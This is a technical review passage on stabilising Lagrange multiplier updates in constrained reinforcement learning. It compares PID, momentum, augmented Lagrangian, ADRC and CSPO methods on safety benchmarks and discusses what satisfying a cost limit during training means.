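Because the right λ scales with the rewards, a designer who multiplies every reward by ten has to multiply all three gains by ten as well to get the same training run. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient:

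(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C, with β = |∇J| / |∇J_C|

This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. At a solution where the cost equals its limit, the two weighted gradients must cancel. Because β makes the gradients equally long, they cancel when their weights are equal, at u = 0.5 or equivalently λ = 1. The right multiplier is therefore close to 1 on any task, which also suggests 1 as a starting value.

They tested this on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Without the scaling, multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, and λ had not reached its final value by the end of training. With the scaling, the cost and return curves were nearly identical at all three reward scales. A ratio based on how far each gradient would shift the policy's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, also worked, but less uniformly.

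The controller still receives the error in the original units of cost. If a designer multiplies the costs and the limit by ten, Δ becomes ten times larger but β keeps the right value of λ at 1, so the gains need to be ten times smaller.

### Momentum and optimism

Sohrabi and colleagues approach the same rule from optimization, where people had tried to improve the multiplier update with standard tools such as momentum. Their method, νPI, has proportional and integral terms but no derivative. It keeps a moving average ξ of the error e:

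ξ_t = ν ξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν) e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + K_P ξ_t + K_I(e_0 + … + e_t)

The number ν sets how much the average depends on the past. At ν = 0 there is no averaging, and each step changes λ by K_I e_t + K_P(e_t − e_{t−1}). If both gains are 1 and the previous error was 10, the change is 2e_t − 10.

| Current error | Change in λ, plain update | Change in λ, νPI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +12 | +14 |
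| 8 | +8 | +6 |
| 4 | +4 | −2 |
| −2 | −2 | −14 |

νPI raises λ faster than the plain update does when the violation is getting worse, and more slowly when the violation is shrinking a little. When the violation is shrinking quickly, νPI avoids overshoot by starting to lower λ while the cost is still over the limit.

Momentum does the reverse. It adds a fraction m of the previous change in λ to the current one, which speeds up ordinary minimization when successive gradients agree. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that common momentum methods are special cases of νPI. For the classic form, known as Polyak momentum, the equivalent proportional gain is

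K_P = −K_I m/(1 − m)

with ν = m. Positive momentum thus amounts to a negative proportional gain, which removes damping. It keeps raising λ because of old violations, sometimes after the cost has fallen below the limit. In the worked example with K_I = 0.05, momentum of 0.5 gives K_P = −0.05 and cancels about half of the task's natural damping. At roughly 0.7 the oscillations stop dying out, and at 0.9, a customary value in minimization, they grow.

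Sohrabi and colleagues tested this on a small classification problem with 70 constraints, one for each training example. Every method that did not diverge classified the data perfectly, but only νPI found the correct multipliers. It needed a K_P of at least 1, and larger values widened the range of integral gains that worked.

They also tested νPI on the image classifier with a 30 per cent limit on the connections in each layer.

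| Multiplier update | Layers relative to the limit (points) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.8 to 5.2 below | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| Momentum 0.3 | 26.3 to 2.3 below | 91.9% | 82.5% |
| Reset to zero when satisfied | 0.0 to 1.2 above | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| νPI, K_P = 8 | 1.7 below to 0.1 above | 95.1% | 86.2% |

One value of K_P worked for all layers. In a version with a single limit for the whole network, raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot until the network ended slightly over the limit. A designer can therefore find a suitable value by bisection, which still takes several training runs.

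A fairness experiment trained a classifier on census data to give positive predictions at the same rate in ten groups of people. With no averaging (ν = 0), the update responded quickly, but the proportional term amplified noise and the multipliers became unstable, more so at higher K_P. Each update measured the constraints on the entire training set, so the noise presumably came from the classifier changing between measurements. With ν = 0.99, the multipliers settled faster than under the plain update, and training accuracy was 92.4 per cent instead of 89. In every run, the largest violation at the end was about 1.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a classifier trained without constraints.

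When K_P equals K_I and ν is zero, νPI adds K_I(2e_t − e_{t−1}) to λ, where e_t is the current error. This is the optimistic gradient method, which Moskovitz and colleagues explain as using the latest gradient as a guess at the next one. They studied it because, on convex problems, ordinary gradient updates guarantee only that the average of the policies seen in training approaches the solution. The latest policy may keep circling the solution, and averaging neural network parameters does not fix this.

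*ReLOAD* proves that making only the multiplier's update optimistic is not always enough for convergence. In its example, one player picks x to minimize xy and the other picks y to maximize it. If only one player's update is optimistic, the two circle the solution indefinitely. *ReLOAD* therefore makes both the policy and multiplier updates optimistic.

Proportional control can still work there despite this result. The game has no damping of its own, and simultaneous finite steps make the cycle grow. For small steps, the damping from an optimistic update with K_P = K_I just cancels this growth, while a larger K_P makes the cycle shrink. Being able to set K_P independently is therefore an advantage over the standard optimistic update.

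### A quadratic penalty in the policy's objective

A much older way to damp the multiplier changes the policy's objective instead of the controller. The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, subtracts a quadratic penalty as well as the linear one. For an equality constraint g = 0, the policy maximizes

J − λg − (c/2)g²

The gradient of the two penalty terms is −(λ + cg)∇g. The policy therefore learns as if its multiplier were λ + cg, the stored multiplier plus a proportional term with gain c.

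*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same sequence of parameters for equality constraints if they start from matching values and take one gradient step per multiplier update. For inequality constraints, the sequences differ because the methods clip at different points, but both methods are stable at the same solutions.

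Stooke and colleagues list an extra curvature term, cg∇²g, as a drawback of the quadratic penalty, but their own equation contains the same term. It appears within A = ∇²f + λ∇²g because λ there includes the proportional part K_P g.

The equivalence also explains why damping mattered when minimizing cos(x) with sin(x) at or below ε, a problem no fixed weight could solve. For ε = 0.5, the solution is x = 30°, where A is −1.15. This negative friction makes the plain update move away from the solution. A proportional term adds K_P cos²(x), which is 0.75K_P at the solution, so the total friction becomes positive once K_P exceeds 1.54. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, a large enough proportional gain makes any strict local solution stable if the step sizes are small enough.

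They also show that a gain c above some finite threshold removes oscillations near a solution. The threshold depends on the solution, which is unknown beforehand, and very large gains make the problem ill-conditioned, which may slow convergence. They suggest increasing c gradually, using schedules from augmented Lagrangian methods.

The equivalence no longer holds when the policy takes several gradient steps per multiplier update, because the quadratic penalty recalculates cg at every step, while a controller holds λ fixed until the next measurement. Stooke and colleagues took eight gradient steps per update, so the theorem does not cover their experiments. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases.

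*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a proportional term to the constraint weight in PPO. The method, APPO, weights the cost gradient by max(0, λ + σ × excess), where σ is the penalty factor and the excess is the estimated cost minus the limit, with the estimate changing as the policy changes during the update. If λ = 3.5, σ = 0.35 and the limit is 25, the penalty applies once the estimated cost exceeds 15. After the policy update, APPO adds σ times the excess to λ, so σ is both the proportional and the integral gain. APPO increases σ by a set factor whenever the measured violation exceeds 1/σ.

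Dai and colleagues compared APPO with the plain update and the PID Lagrangian method on eight tasks. The table gives the final return on the four navigation tasks, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | Plain update | PID Lagrangian | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) | 23.6 (24.3) |
| Car, Goal | 28.1 (20.2) | 15.5 (24.2) | 28.1 (18.5) |
| Point, Button | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) | 8.6 (20.4) |
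| Car, Button | 1.8 (23.9) | 1.0 (20.7) | 2.2 (23.9) |

All the average costs are within the limit, but the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the PID controller on the first task is ±30. On the other four tasks, which involve running or circling, the PID controller beat the plain update on three and came close to APPO, slightly outperforming it on one.

The method's poor returns on the navigation tasks are hard to reconcile with the robustness that Stooke and colleagues reported. Dai and colleagues say that the method has three sensitive gains that are slow to tune, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds that good gains rarely transfer between tasks. The robustness result also covered only the choice of K_I once a suitable K_P was in place, and on three of the four environments the reported metric was total violation during training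 rather than final return.

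## Noise, delay and the choice of gains

Stooke and colleagues showed that a proportional term damps the plain update's oscillations over a wide range of integral gains. Later papers compared PID control with the plain update on more tasks, and PID often did no better. Most of these papers ran PID at a single setting, so their results are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The right setting is hard to find because noise and delay limit how strongly any controller can act, and the policy's response to λ changes during training.

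### What limits the gains

If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over a batch of 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7. For a policy exactly at a limit of 25, the batch average will therefore often fall below 18 or above 32. In the worked example with K_P = 0.35, this noise alone would move λ by about 2.3 per batch.

Smoothing reduces the noise but relies on older data. If the newest batch gets 5 per cent of the weight, as in Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, the noise in λ drops to about 0.4, but the average age of the data rises to 19 batches. In the worked example, this delay removes most of the improvement over the plain update. With K_I = 0.05 and K_P = 0.35, adding the smoothing makes the cost oscillate again, and the swings take 12 iterations to halve, compared with 14 under the plain update. Smoothing is harmless only if the loop is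 slow compared with the averaging.

The multiplier also affects the cost with a delay. A new λ has its first effect in the next batch, after one policy update, and each update moves the policy only a little. In the *CSPO* experiments, for instance, an update stops early once the policy has moved by a KL divergence of 0.02. A change in λ may therefore take several updates to have its full effect on the cost.

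The table gives the longest delay for which the oscillations in the worked example do not grow. The last column repeats the calculation for a policy whose cost responds twice as strongly to λ.

| K_P | K_I | Longest tolerable delay (iterations) | Same, with twice the response to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 55 | 25 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

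A moderate proportional term nearly doubles the tolerable delay, but a large one makes the loop more fragile than it is with the plain update, even though it gave a lower peak cost when there was no delay. The slow integral controller tolerates almost any delay, but its constraint violations last a long time.

The last column matters because the response to λ changes as the policy learns. An untrained robot may barely react to a higher penalty, while a skilled one can switch to a safer route within a few updates. Gains that suit the untrained robot can be too high for the skilled one. An engineer would normally measure the system's response and set the gains from that, but here the measurement would take a training run, and the result would apply to only part of that run.

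### PID against the plain update

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot and a cost limit of 25. The experiments used PPO and the implementations in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. The PID controller had no derivative term. The table shows the best return each rule reached while the cost was within the limit, and the share of training steps in which the cost exceeded the limit after first coming down to it. The figures are averages over six runs.

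| Task | Plain update: best return | Plain update: steps in violation | PID: best return | PID: steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | – | limit never reached |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

PID control gave a smoother λ on all four tasks but was clearly better on only two. On the Goal task, its cost never fell to the limit. Spoor and colleagues concluded that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains instead of solving it, because the result now depends on them.

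The same version of the study compared the plain update with fixed multipliers, training policies at 25 values of λ for each task and picking the value at which the average cost met the limit. The plain update matched the return of this fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and exceeded it on Button and Push, although the fixed value was supposed to be optimal. The learning curves suggest that the plain update did better because it starts with λ at 0.001, so the policy first learns the task almost without a penalty and is then pulled back to the limit. A fixed multiplier penalizes hazards from the start, before the policy has learned to earn reward, so return rises more slowly. Training on Push had not converged, so the fixed multiplier might have caught up later.

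A much larger revision from March 2026 covers 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. It again tested 25 fixed multipliers per task, now with two cost limits per task and ten random seeds per setting. It also used Stooke and colleagues' gradient scaling, whose absence Spoor and colleagues had named as a main limitation of the first version.

Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost ended above the limit in 4 cases with the plain update, 7 with PID control and 7 with the best fixed multiplier. These counts are a coarse measure, because a method designed to bring the cost exactly to the limit should end slightly above it about half the time, and a difference of three cases out of 16 could easily be chance. Still, they give no sign that PID control at this setting keeps the cost within the limit more reliably.

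In the first version, return rose almost linearly with the permitted cost, so one multiplier would have suited nearly every limit on a given task. In the revision's larger study, the slope differed between limits on the same task. A rule that does well at one limit may therefore do badly at another, and most papers test only one. The trade-off between return and cost also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on the Circle task, PPO achieved a better trade-off than soft actor-critic, which reuses old data.

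The main reservation about both versions is that they tested PID control at only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. These gains are very low. An excess cost of 25 adds only 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term, and the integral term needs 400 iterations at that excess to raise λ by 1. Stooke and colleagues had mostly used proportional gains between 0.1 and 1. In the first version's form of the rule, the plain update's gain was 0.035, 350 times the PID controller's integral gain.

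The comparison was therefore closer to fast versus very slow integral control. In the worked example, K_I = 0.0001 is too low to cause oscillation even without a proportional term, and the excess cost takes about 690 iterations to halve. One would expect such a slow controller to produce both the smooth multiplier and the failure to reach the limit on the Goal task. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration, and they leave the choice of gains open. Their study shows that PID control can fail at a plausible-looking setting, but it can't show how a well-tuned controller would compare.

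### Estimating the drift

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (January 2026) tries to make the controller less dependent on its gains. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an approach from industrial engineering that estimates whatever is disturbing the system and cancels it. A driver using it would know how much the brake normally slows the car. If the car slowed less than that, the driver would attribute the difference to the hill and press just enough harder to make up for it.

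The method treats the cost as if λ directly controlled its acceleration:

J_C″ = f − λ

Here f stands for everything that the model leaves out, including the pull of the reward, changes in the policy and sampling noise. An observer, which is a small running calculation, keeps an estimate f̂ and moves it toward the value of f implied by recent costs:

f̂′ = ω_o(f − f̂)

A larger observer gain ω_o makes the estimate follow changes faster. The multiplier is then

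λ = a(J_C − r) + b(J_C′ − r′) + f̂ − r″

where a and b are gains that the designer chooses and r is a moving target for the cost. The estimate f̂ cancels the drift, and the other terms steer the cost toward r.

The target starts at the policy's initial cost and approaches the limit gradually. If the initial cost J₀ is momentarily steady,

r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ct)exp(−ct)

With an initial cost of 60, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is 50.8 after 10 iterations, 32.0 after 30 and 26.4 after 50. The controller thus allows early violations by design, to avoid a sudden large penalty. The formula can also penalize a feasible policy if the initial cost is below the limit. With an initial cost of 5, the target after 10 iterations is only 10.3, so a policy with a cost of 15 incurs a penalty.

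Substituting the observer into the formula for λ gives a PID controller acting on J_C − r, with

K_P = a + ω_o b, K_I = ω_o a, K_D = ω_o + b

If r is constant and equal to d, this is ordinary PID control. The method requires a and b to be positive, which makes K_P K_D greater than K_I. The plain update, with K_P = K_D = 0, fails this condition, and so does the paper's baseline PID controller, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01. Neither is therefore a special case of the method, although the paper concludes that PID and the plain update both are. The method adds two things to PID control, the moving target and a rule for choosing the gains.

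That rule computes a lower bound for ω_o from recent costs. One part of the bound is (L₁ − a)/b, where L₁ measures how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost. With the default a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, an L₁ of only 0.2 requires ω_o to exceed 10. This gives an integral gain above 1, a hundred times the baseline's, and a derivative gain a thousand times the baseline's. The method estimates L₁ as the largest ratio seen so far between differences of measured costs. Noise inflates this maximum, especially when two successive costs are nearly equal and the denominator is close to zero. A comparison with PID at its default gains may therefore partly measure the effect of higher gains.

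The experiments covered Car, Racecar and the four-legged Ant on four tasks each, with five random seeds and four learning algorithms. PPO and the related TRPO learn only from fresh data, while DDPG and TD3 reuse old data. For the main PPO results, the table gives the share of training episodes with a cost above 25 and, in brackets, the average cost during training.

| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
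|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 90% (84) | 85% (69) | 50% (34) |
| Car, Circle | 47% (34) | 53% (31) | 21% (19) |
| Racecar, Goal | 81% (54) | 72% (49) | 47% (30) |
| Racecar, Push | 58% (36) | 71% (50) | 47% (29) |

ADRC reduced the share of violating episodes by 33 to 60 per cent relative to PID, although its average cost stayed above the limit on three of the four tasks. PID did worse than the plain update on two of them. The standard deviations are mostly between 13 and 25 percentage points, so the individual figures are rough, but ADRC had the lowest share of violating episodes on all four tasks.

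The paper's abstract reports larger reductions, of up to 74 per cent in the violation rate, 89 per cent in the size of violations and 67 per cent in average cost. All three come from a sensitivity test on the Racecar's Goal task with a = 0.01, where the violation rate was 20.4 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for PID. This was the best of three values tested for a, while PID kept its default gains. An appendix lists the same three ADRC results under a different task and algorithm, but gives a violation rate of 23.8 per cent for a = 0.01.

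The sensitivity tests don't support the claim that tuning is no longer necessary. With PPO on the Car's Push task, the violation rate was 86 per cent at a = 1, 16 per cent at a = 0.1 and 43 per cent at a = 0.01. The rate at a = 1 was higher than with PID (67 per cent) or the plain update (46 per cent). Increasing the speed c of the moving target in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.25 gave rates of 45, 16, 57, 12 and 34 per cent. A real effect of c would probably not alternate like this, so the differences between runs seem to be larger than the effect of c. The default setting had a rate of 16 per cent in this test but 42 per cent in the five-seed comparison on the same task.

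ADRC achieves some of its improvement by keeping the cost far below the limit. On a velocity task with the one-legged Hopper, ADRC combined with TRPO cut the violation rate from 39 to 1 per cent, but the average cost fell to 12, less than half the limit, and the return fell by a quarter. On the Swimmer robot, the same combination cut violations from 35 to 11 per cent and raised the return. ADRC did well in most tests with TRPO or PPO. With the algorithms that reuse old data, the improvements were smaller and less consistent, and the paper's tables for two tasks contain the same results with the PID and plain labels swapped.

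Removing either the moving target or the adaptive observer gain raised the violation rate on the Racecar's Goal task from 33 per cent to between 54 and 65 per cent, so both parts seem to help there. Even then, the rate stayed below PID's 79 per cent. On the Car's Button task with PPO, removing the moving target made almost no difference.

A robustness test added noise of increasing strength on the Swimmer. The violation rate stayed between 6 and 24 per cent, but the return fell from 35.7 without noise to 12.4 at the highest level. The PID result listed beside these comes from the noise-free comparison, so the test does not show which controller performs better under noise.

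The stability analysis bounds how far the cost can stay from its target. If f never changes faster than a rate L_f, and if b² is at least 4a, the eventual distance is at most

L_f / (a ω_o)

The default gains do not meet the second condition, since b² is 0.0001 and 4a is 0.4. The paper's more general bound covers this case but is about 40 times wider at the same L_f and ω_o. The paper's estimate of L_f also grows with the highest permitted multiplier, which is 100 in the experiments, so the guaranteed distance can be far larger than the cost limit.

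A more basic difficulty is that raising ω_o always improves the bound. This is because the continuous-time model assumes that λ acts on the cost's acceleration without delay. In actual training, λ changes once per batch, and the calculation with delays above shows how strong gains can then destabilize the loop. The paper describes its model as a local abstraction and does not claim that every episode will be safe or that the policy will find the best solution. The bound is a reasonable argument for why an observer could help, but it does not guarantee how a training run will behave.

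### Scaling the correction to the constraint's slope

*CSPO* (constraint-sensitive policy optimization, June 2026) addresses the changing response to λ. It keeps the plain update for λ and adds a correction to the policy's objective whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters.

If the excess cost g changes linearly near the current policy, the shortest change in the parameters that brings the cost to the limit is

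−(g / |∇g|²) ∇g

and its length is g/|∇g|. With an excess of 10 and a gradient of length 5, the limit is a distance of 2 away. With a gradient of length 50, it is only 0.2 away, and a step of the first length would overshoot badly. Because gradient estimates are noisy, the method aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess. It does this by adding a penalty of (α/2)g²/|∇g|² while g is positive. The policy then learns as if its multiplier were

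λ + αg/|∇g|²

The added part is a proportional term with a gain of α/|∇g|². Raising the multiplier by one unit changes the cost in proportion to |∇g|², so dividing by |∇g|² keeps the strength of the correction constant. If the policy becomes twice as responsive to the penalty, the proportional gain halves. APPO's penalty factor does not adjust to |∇g|. The training step also multiplies the correction by a learning rate, so α sets the correction's relative strength, not the fraction of the excess removed per step.

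The correction vanishes below the limit, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem, but it also damps only the half of each oscillation above the limit. The paper proves that a small enough step reduces the cost if the cost exceeds the limit by more than a threshold proportional to 1/α. The threshold also grows with the reward gradient, because a strong pull toward reward can outweigh a small correction.

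The experiments used nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives selected results from the last 100 iterations as interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the data. Costs are in brackets.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | Plain update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 23.1 (24.3) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Point, Button | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.0 (25.2) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
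| Car, Goal | 27.1 (24.0) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| HalfCheetah, velocity | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,771 (23.1) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper, velocity | 1,692 (7.1) | 1,230 (23.6) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |

CSPO kept its cost within the limit on all nine tasks. The plain update and PID control each exceeded it on four, though sometimes by less than one unit. On the navigation tasks, CSPO's return was only slightly higher than APPO's. PID control did very badly on those tasks, as it had in Dai and colleagues' comparison, but its return on HalfCheetah was far higher than CSPO's.

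The paper also measures how many iterations each method needs to get back to the limit after exceeding it. Averages for the nine tasks range from 2.3 to 8.2 for CSPO, 3.0 to 5.2 for APPO, 5.0 to 12.8 for PID and 5.1 to 26.3 for the plain update. PID recovered faster than the plain update on seven tasks, as control theory predicts, even where its return was poor. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five velocity tasks.

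On the Humanoid, CSPO took 2.3 iterations to recover from a violation where the cost was least sensitive to the parameters and 6.2 where it was most sensitive, with smaller differences on Ant and HalfCheetah. With perfect scaling, the recovery times would have been equal. *CSPO* interprets the slower recovery as deliberate caution, because a large step would overshoot where the cost is so sensitive. The slower recovery could also mean that the linear approximation is less accurate there. In either case, the method needs a reliable estimate of the cost gradient, and *CSPO* notes that rare or abrupt costs can make that estimate noisy.

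CSPO used α = 0.3 on the navigation tasks and 0.85 on the velocity tasks, while each competing method kept one setting for all nine tasks. APPO's penalty factor, for example, was always 0.2. Separate factors for the two kinds of task might have narrowed the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the scaling. *CSPO* also tested a version that automatically sets α to the excess cost divided by the limit, kept between 0 and 1. It controlled the cost about as well as a tuned constant but did not consistently improve the return. Comparing this version with the baselines would be fairer, since its α does not have to be chosen for each task.

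A further test varied the starting value and the gain of λ. CSPO reached similar final results with starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but starting at 0.1 lowered its return and left part of the cost allowance unused. Changing the gain mainly affected early training. The plain update was more sensitive to both settings. This is good evidence that a direct correction reduces some of the reliance on λ, but the test did not include PID control or APPO, which also add a proportional response.

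Another way to reduce the dependence on gains is to change how fast the policy learns. A larger λ gives the cost's curvature more weight in the training objective, so a step that was safe at a low λ can become too long at a high one. *CSPO* describes a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that combines PID control with a policy learning rate that depends on λ, and notes that this adds settings to tune. It also makes the ratio between the learning speeds of the policy and λ change during training, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* identifies that ratio as a source of sensitivity.

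Nobody in these comparisons tuned the PID gains for each task. Spoor and colleagues used an integral gain one hundredth of that in the ADRC experiments, yet both sets of results appear under the same method name. A fair test would give every rule the same number of tuning runs, then evaluate the chosen settings on seeds and cost limits not used in tuning.

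## What it means to satisfy a constraint during learning

The experiments so far measured safety by the final cost, the share of training episodes over the limit, or the time a method took to recover. These measures correspond to different claims, and some can be true of a training run while others are false. Suppose the limit is 25 and six successive policies have true average costs of 10, 40, 45, 20, 15 and 20. Suppose also that four episodes of the last policy cost 0, 0, 80 and 0.

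| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy is feasible | 20 is below 25 | True |
| The average over training is feasible | 150 / 6 = 25 | True |
| Every policy is feasible | Two policies cost 40 and 45 | False |
| Every episode is within the limit | One episode costs 80 | False |
| Every state is safe | The robot spends 80 steps in hazards | False |

If every state is safe, all the other claims hold. If every episode is within the limit, every policy is feasible, including the final one, and the average over training is also within the limit. None of these implications holds in reverse, and we can't infer anything about the average over training from a feasible final policy.

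Stooke and colleagues distinguish two problems. The usual one is to find a single feasible policy with a high return. The one they consider more relevant is to achieve a high return at iteration k while every policy up to k stays within the limit, though they accept that some applications can tolerate a few violations.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a stricter formulation for single episodes, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much this can differ from limiting the average cost. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If average damage is limited to 5 units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. A sixth of its episodes do no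 damage, a third do more than 5 units, and about one in seven does more than 10. An agent that goes left exactly five times earns the same average return and never exceeds 5 units, but it has to keep track of how many times it has gone left.

An average limit restricts bad episodes to some extent. Since costs are never negative, a policy with an average cost of 25 per episode can reach 100 in at most a quarter of its episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar argument for states. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, then at least 95 per cent of episodes contain no unsafe step. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be far too strict. If every bad episode contains 40 unsafe steps, the condition allows only one bad episode in 800.

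### Real equipment and simulation

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes safe exploration, where the constraint must hold throughout training, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must satisfy it. The paper treats alignment fine-tuning and training in simulation as cases of safe convergence. A simulated robot can drive through hazards without harming anyone, so only the policy used outside the simulator needs to satisfy the constraint.

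On real equipment, every policy that runs matters, and if a single episode can injure somebody, every episode matters too. The average over training is the right test only when costs add up and lower costs later make up for earlier excesses. This is roughly true of wear on a robot's joints, an example from Stooke and colleagues, but not of collisions. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) remark in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving overly safely in the next episode does not compensate for crashing a vehicle into a wall. The same applies to a system that learns from live users, because a harmless answer to one person does not make up for a harmful answer to another.

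Oscillation is still a problem in simulation because training has to stop at some point. If training stopped after the third policy in the sequence above, the final policy would have a cost of 45.

### A multiplier that cannot settle

Damping the loop does not always produce a feasible policy. Suppose a task has only two actions. Action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, action B has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 10. A policy that chooses A with probability p has an expected reward of 4 + 6p and an expected cost of 40p, so the best feasible policy chooses A a quarter of the time and has an expected reward of 5.5.

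With a multiplier, A is worth 10 − 40λ and B is worth 4. The policy that maximizes the Lagrangian plays only A when λ is below 0.15 and only B when λ is above it. At exactly 0.15 every policy ties, so knowing the right multiplier does not help to find the right policy. If the policy fully adapts between updates, the plain multiplier update with K_I = 0.001 gives this cycle:

| Iteration | λ | Action | Cost | Return |
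|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | A | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.175 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.165 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.155 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.145 | A | 40 | 10 |

Over a full cycle, the cost averages 10 and the return averages 5.5, which are exactly the best feasible values, yet no policy in the cycle has a cost near 10. Reducing K_I narrows the range of λ, but the policy still alternates between costs of 40 and 0.

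λ is a running sum of past errors, so if λ stays bounded, the total excess does too, and the average excess tends to zero. In this example, λ never reaches 0.18, so the total excess stays below 180 however long training runs.

The policy may also change gradually, as it does under PPO. The probability p of choosing A then passes through a quarter in every cycle without settling there, because return and cost are both linear in p, so the task has no curvature to damp the motion. A proportional term can supply the damping, so a gradual policy with a well-chosen controller can settle at the mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plain update oscillated persistently over 1,000 iterations on a similar problem, whose solution plays its two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7.

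### Making the multiplier part of the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves a more general result with an agent that patrols three places. From the base, it must move to one of two outposts. From an outpost, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent solves the problem by choosing between its two permitted moves with equal probability at each place.

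No fixed pair of multipliers leads to that policy. If both are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that multiplier's outpost forever. If both equal 1, all policies tie. Updating the multipliers does not make the policy converge either. The paper proves that the resulting behaviour still satisfies the constraints on average over time, with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the gain. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, a strictly feasible policy exists, measurements are unbiased, and the agent follows an optimal policy for the current multipliers in each period.

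The guarantee therefore applies to a process that keeps running, and stopping it at any iteration may leave a bad policy. To address this, the paper keeps updating λ after training. During training, the policy receives λ as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for many values of λ. During deployment, the network's parameters stay fixed, while λ starts at zero and follows the plain update. λ records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, so the agent goes to an outpost when the shortfall there grows large enough.

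In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Having λ as an input also lets the policy switch behaviours faster. With ordinary gradient updates on the three-place problem, λ passed the switching point at about rollout 382,000 but kept growing until the policy changed at about rollout 390,000, because the policy had to relearn the other behaviour.

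State augmentation brings the long-run average within the limit. In the two-action example, the agent would still play A in a quarter of the periods, reaching four times the limit each time. That is acceptable for a patrol schedule or a wear budget, but not if each period is a different user's conversation.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts a multiplier, λ, after training, but does not give it to the network as an input. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action. The method multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For two equally likely actions with predicted costs of 0 and 1, λ = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. After each episode, the plain update adjusts λ using the actual cost.

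With the same interaction history, raising λ can never increase the average predicted cost. This does not guarantee meeting the budget, because the prediction covers only the next step and different actions lead to different situations. In all five environments tested, the method had a lower average cost than the same kind of model without the adjustment, but in four of them it also had a lower final return.

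The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of safety measure. On the Ant robot, the method exceeded its budget in 18 per cent of episodes, compared with 36 per cent for the model without the adjustment. But when the method did exceed its budget, it did so by about 12 on average, compared with 6 for the other model, so the average excess across all episodes was about the same. On HalfCheetah, the method had a lower average cost than the unadjusted model but exceeded its budget more often.

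### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

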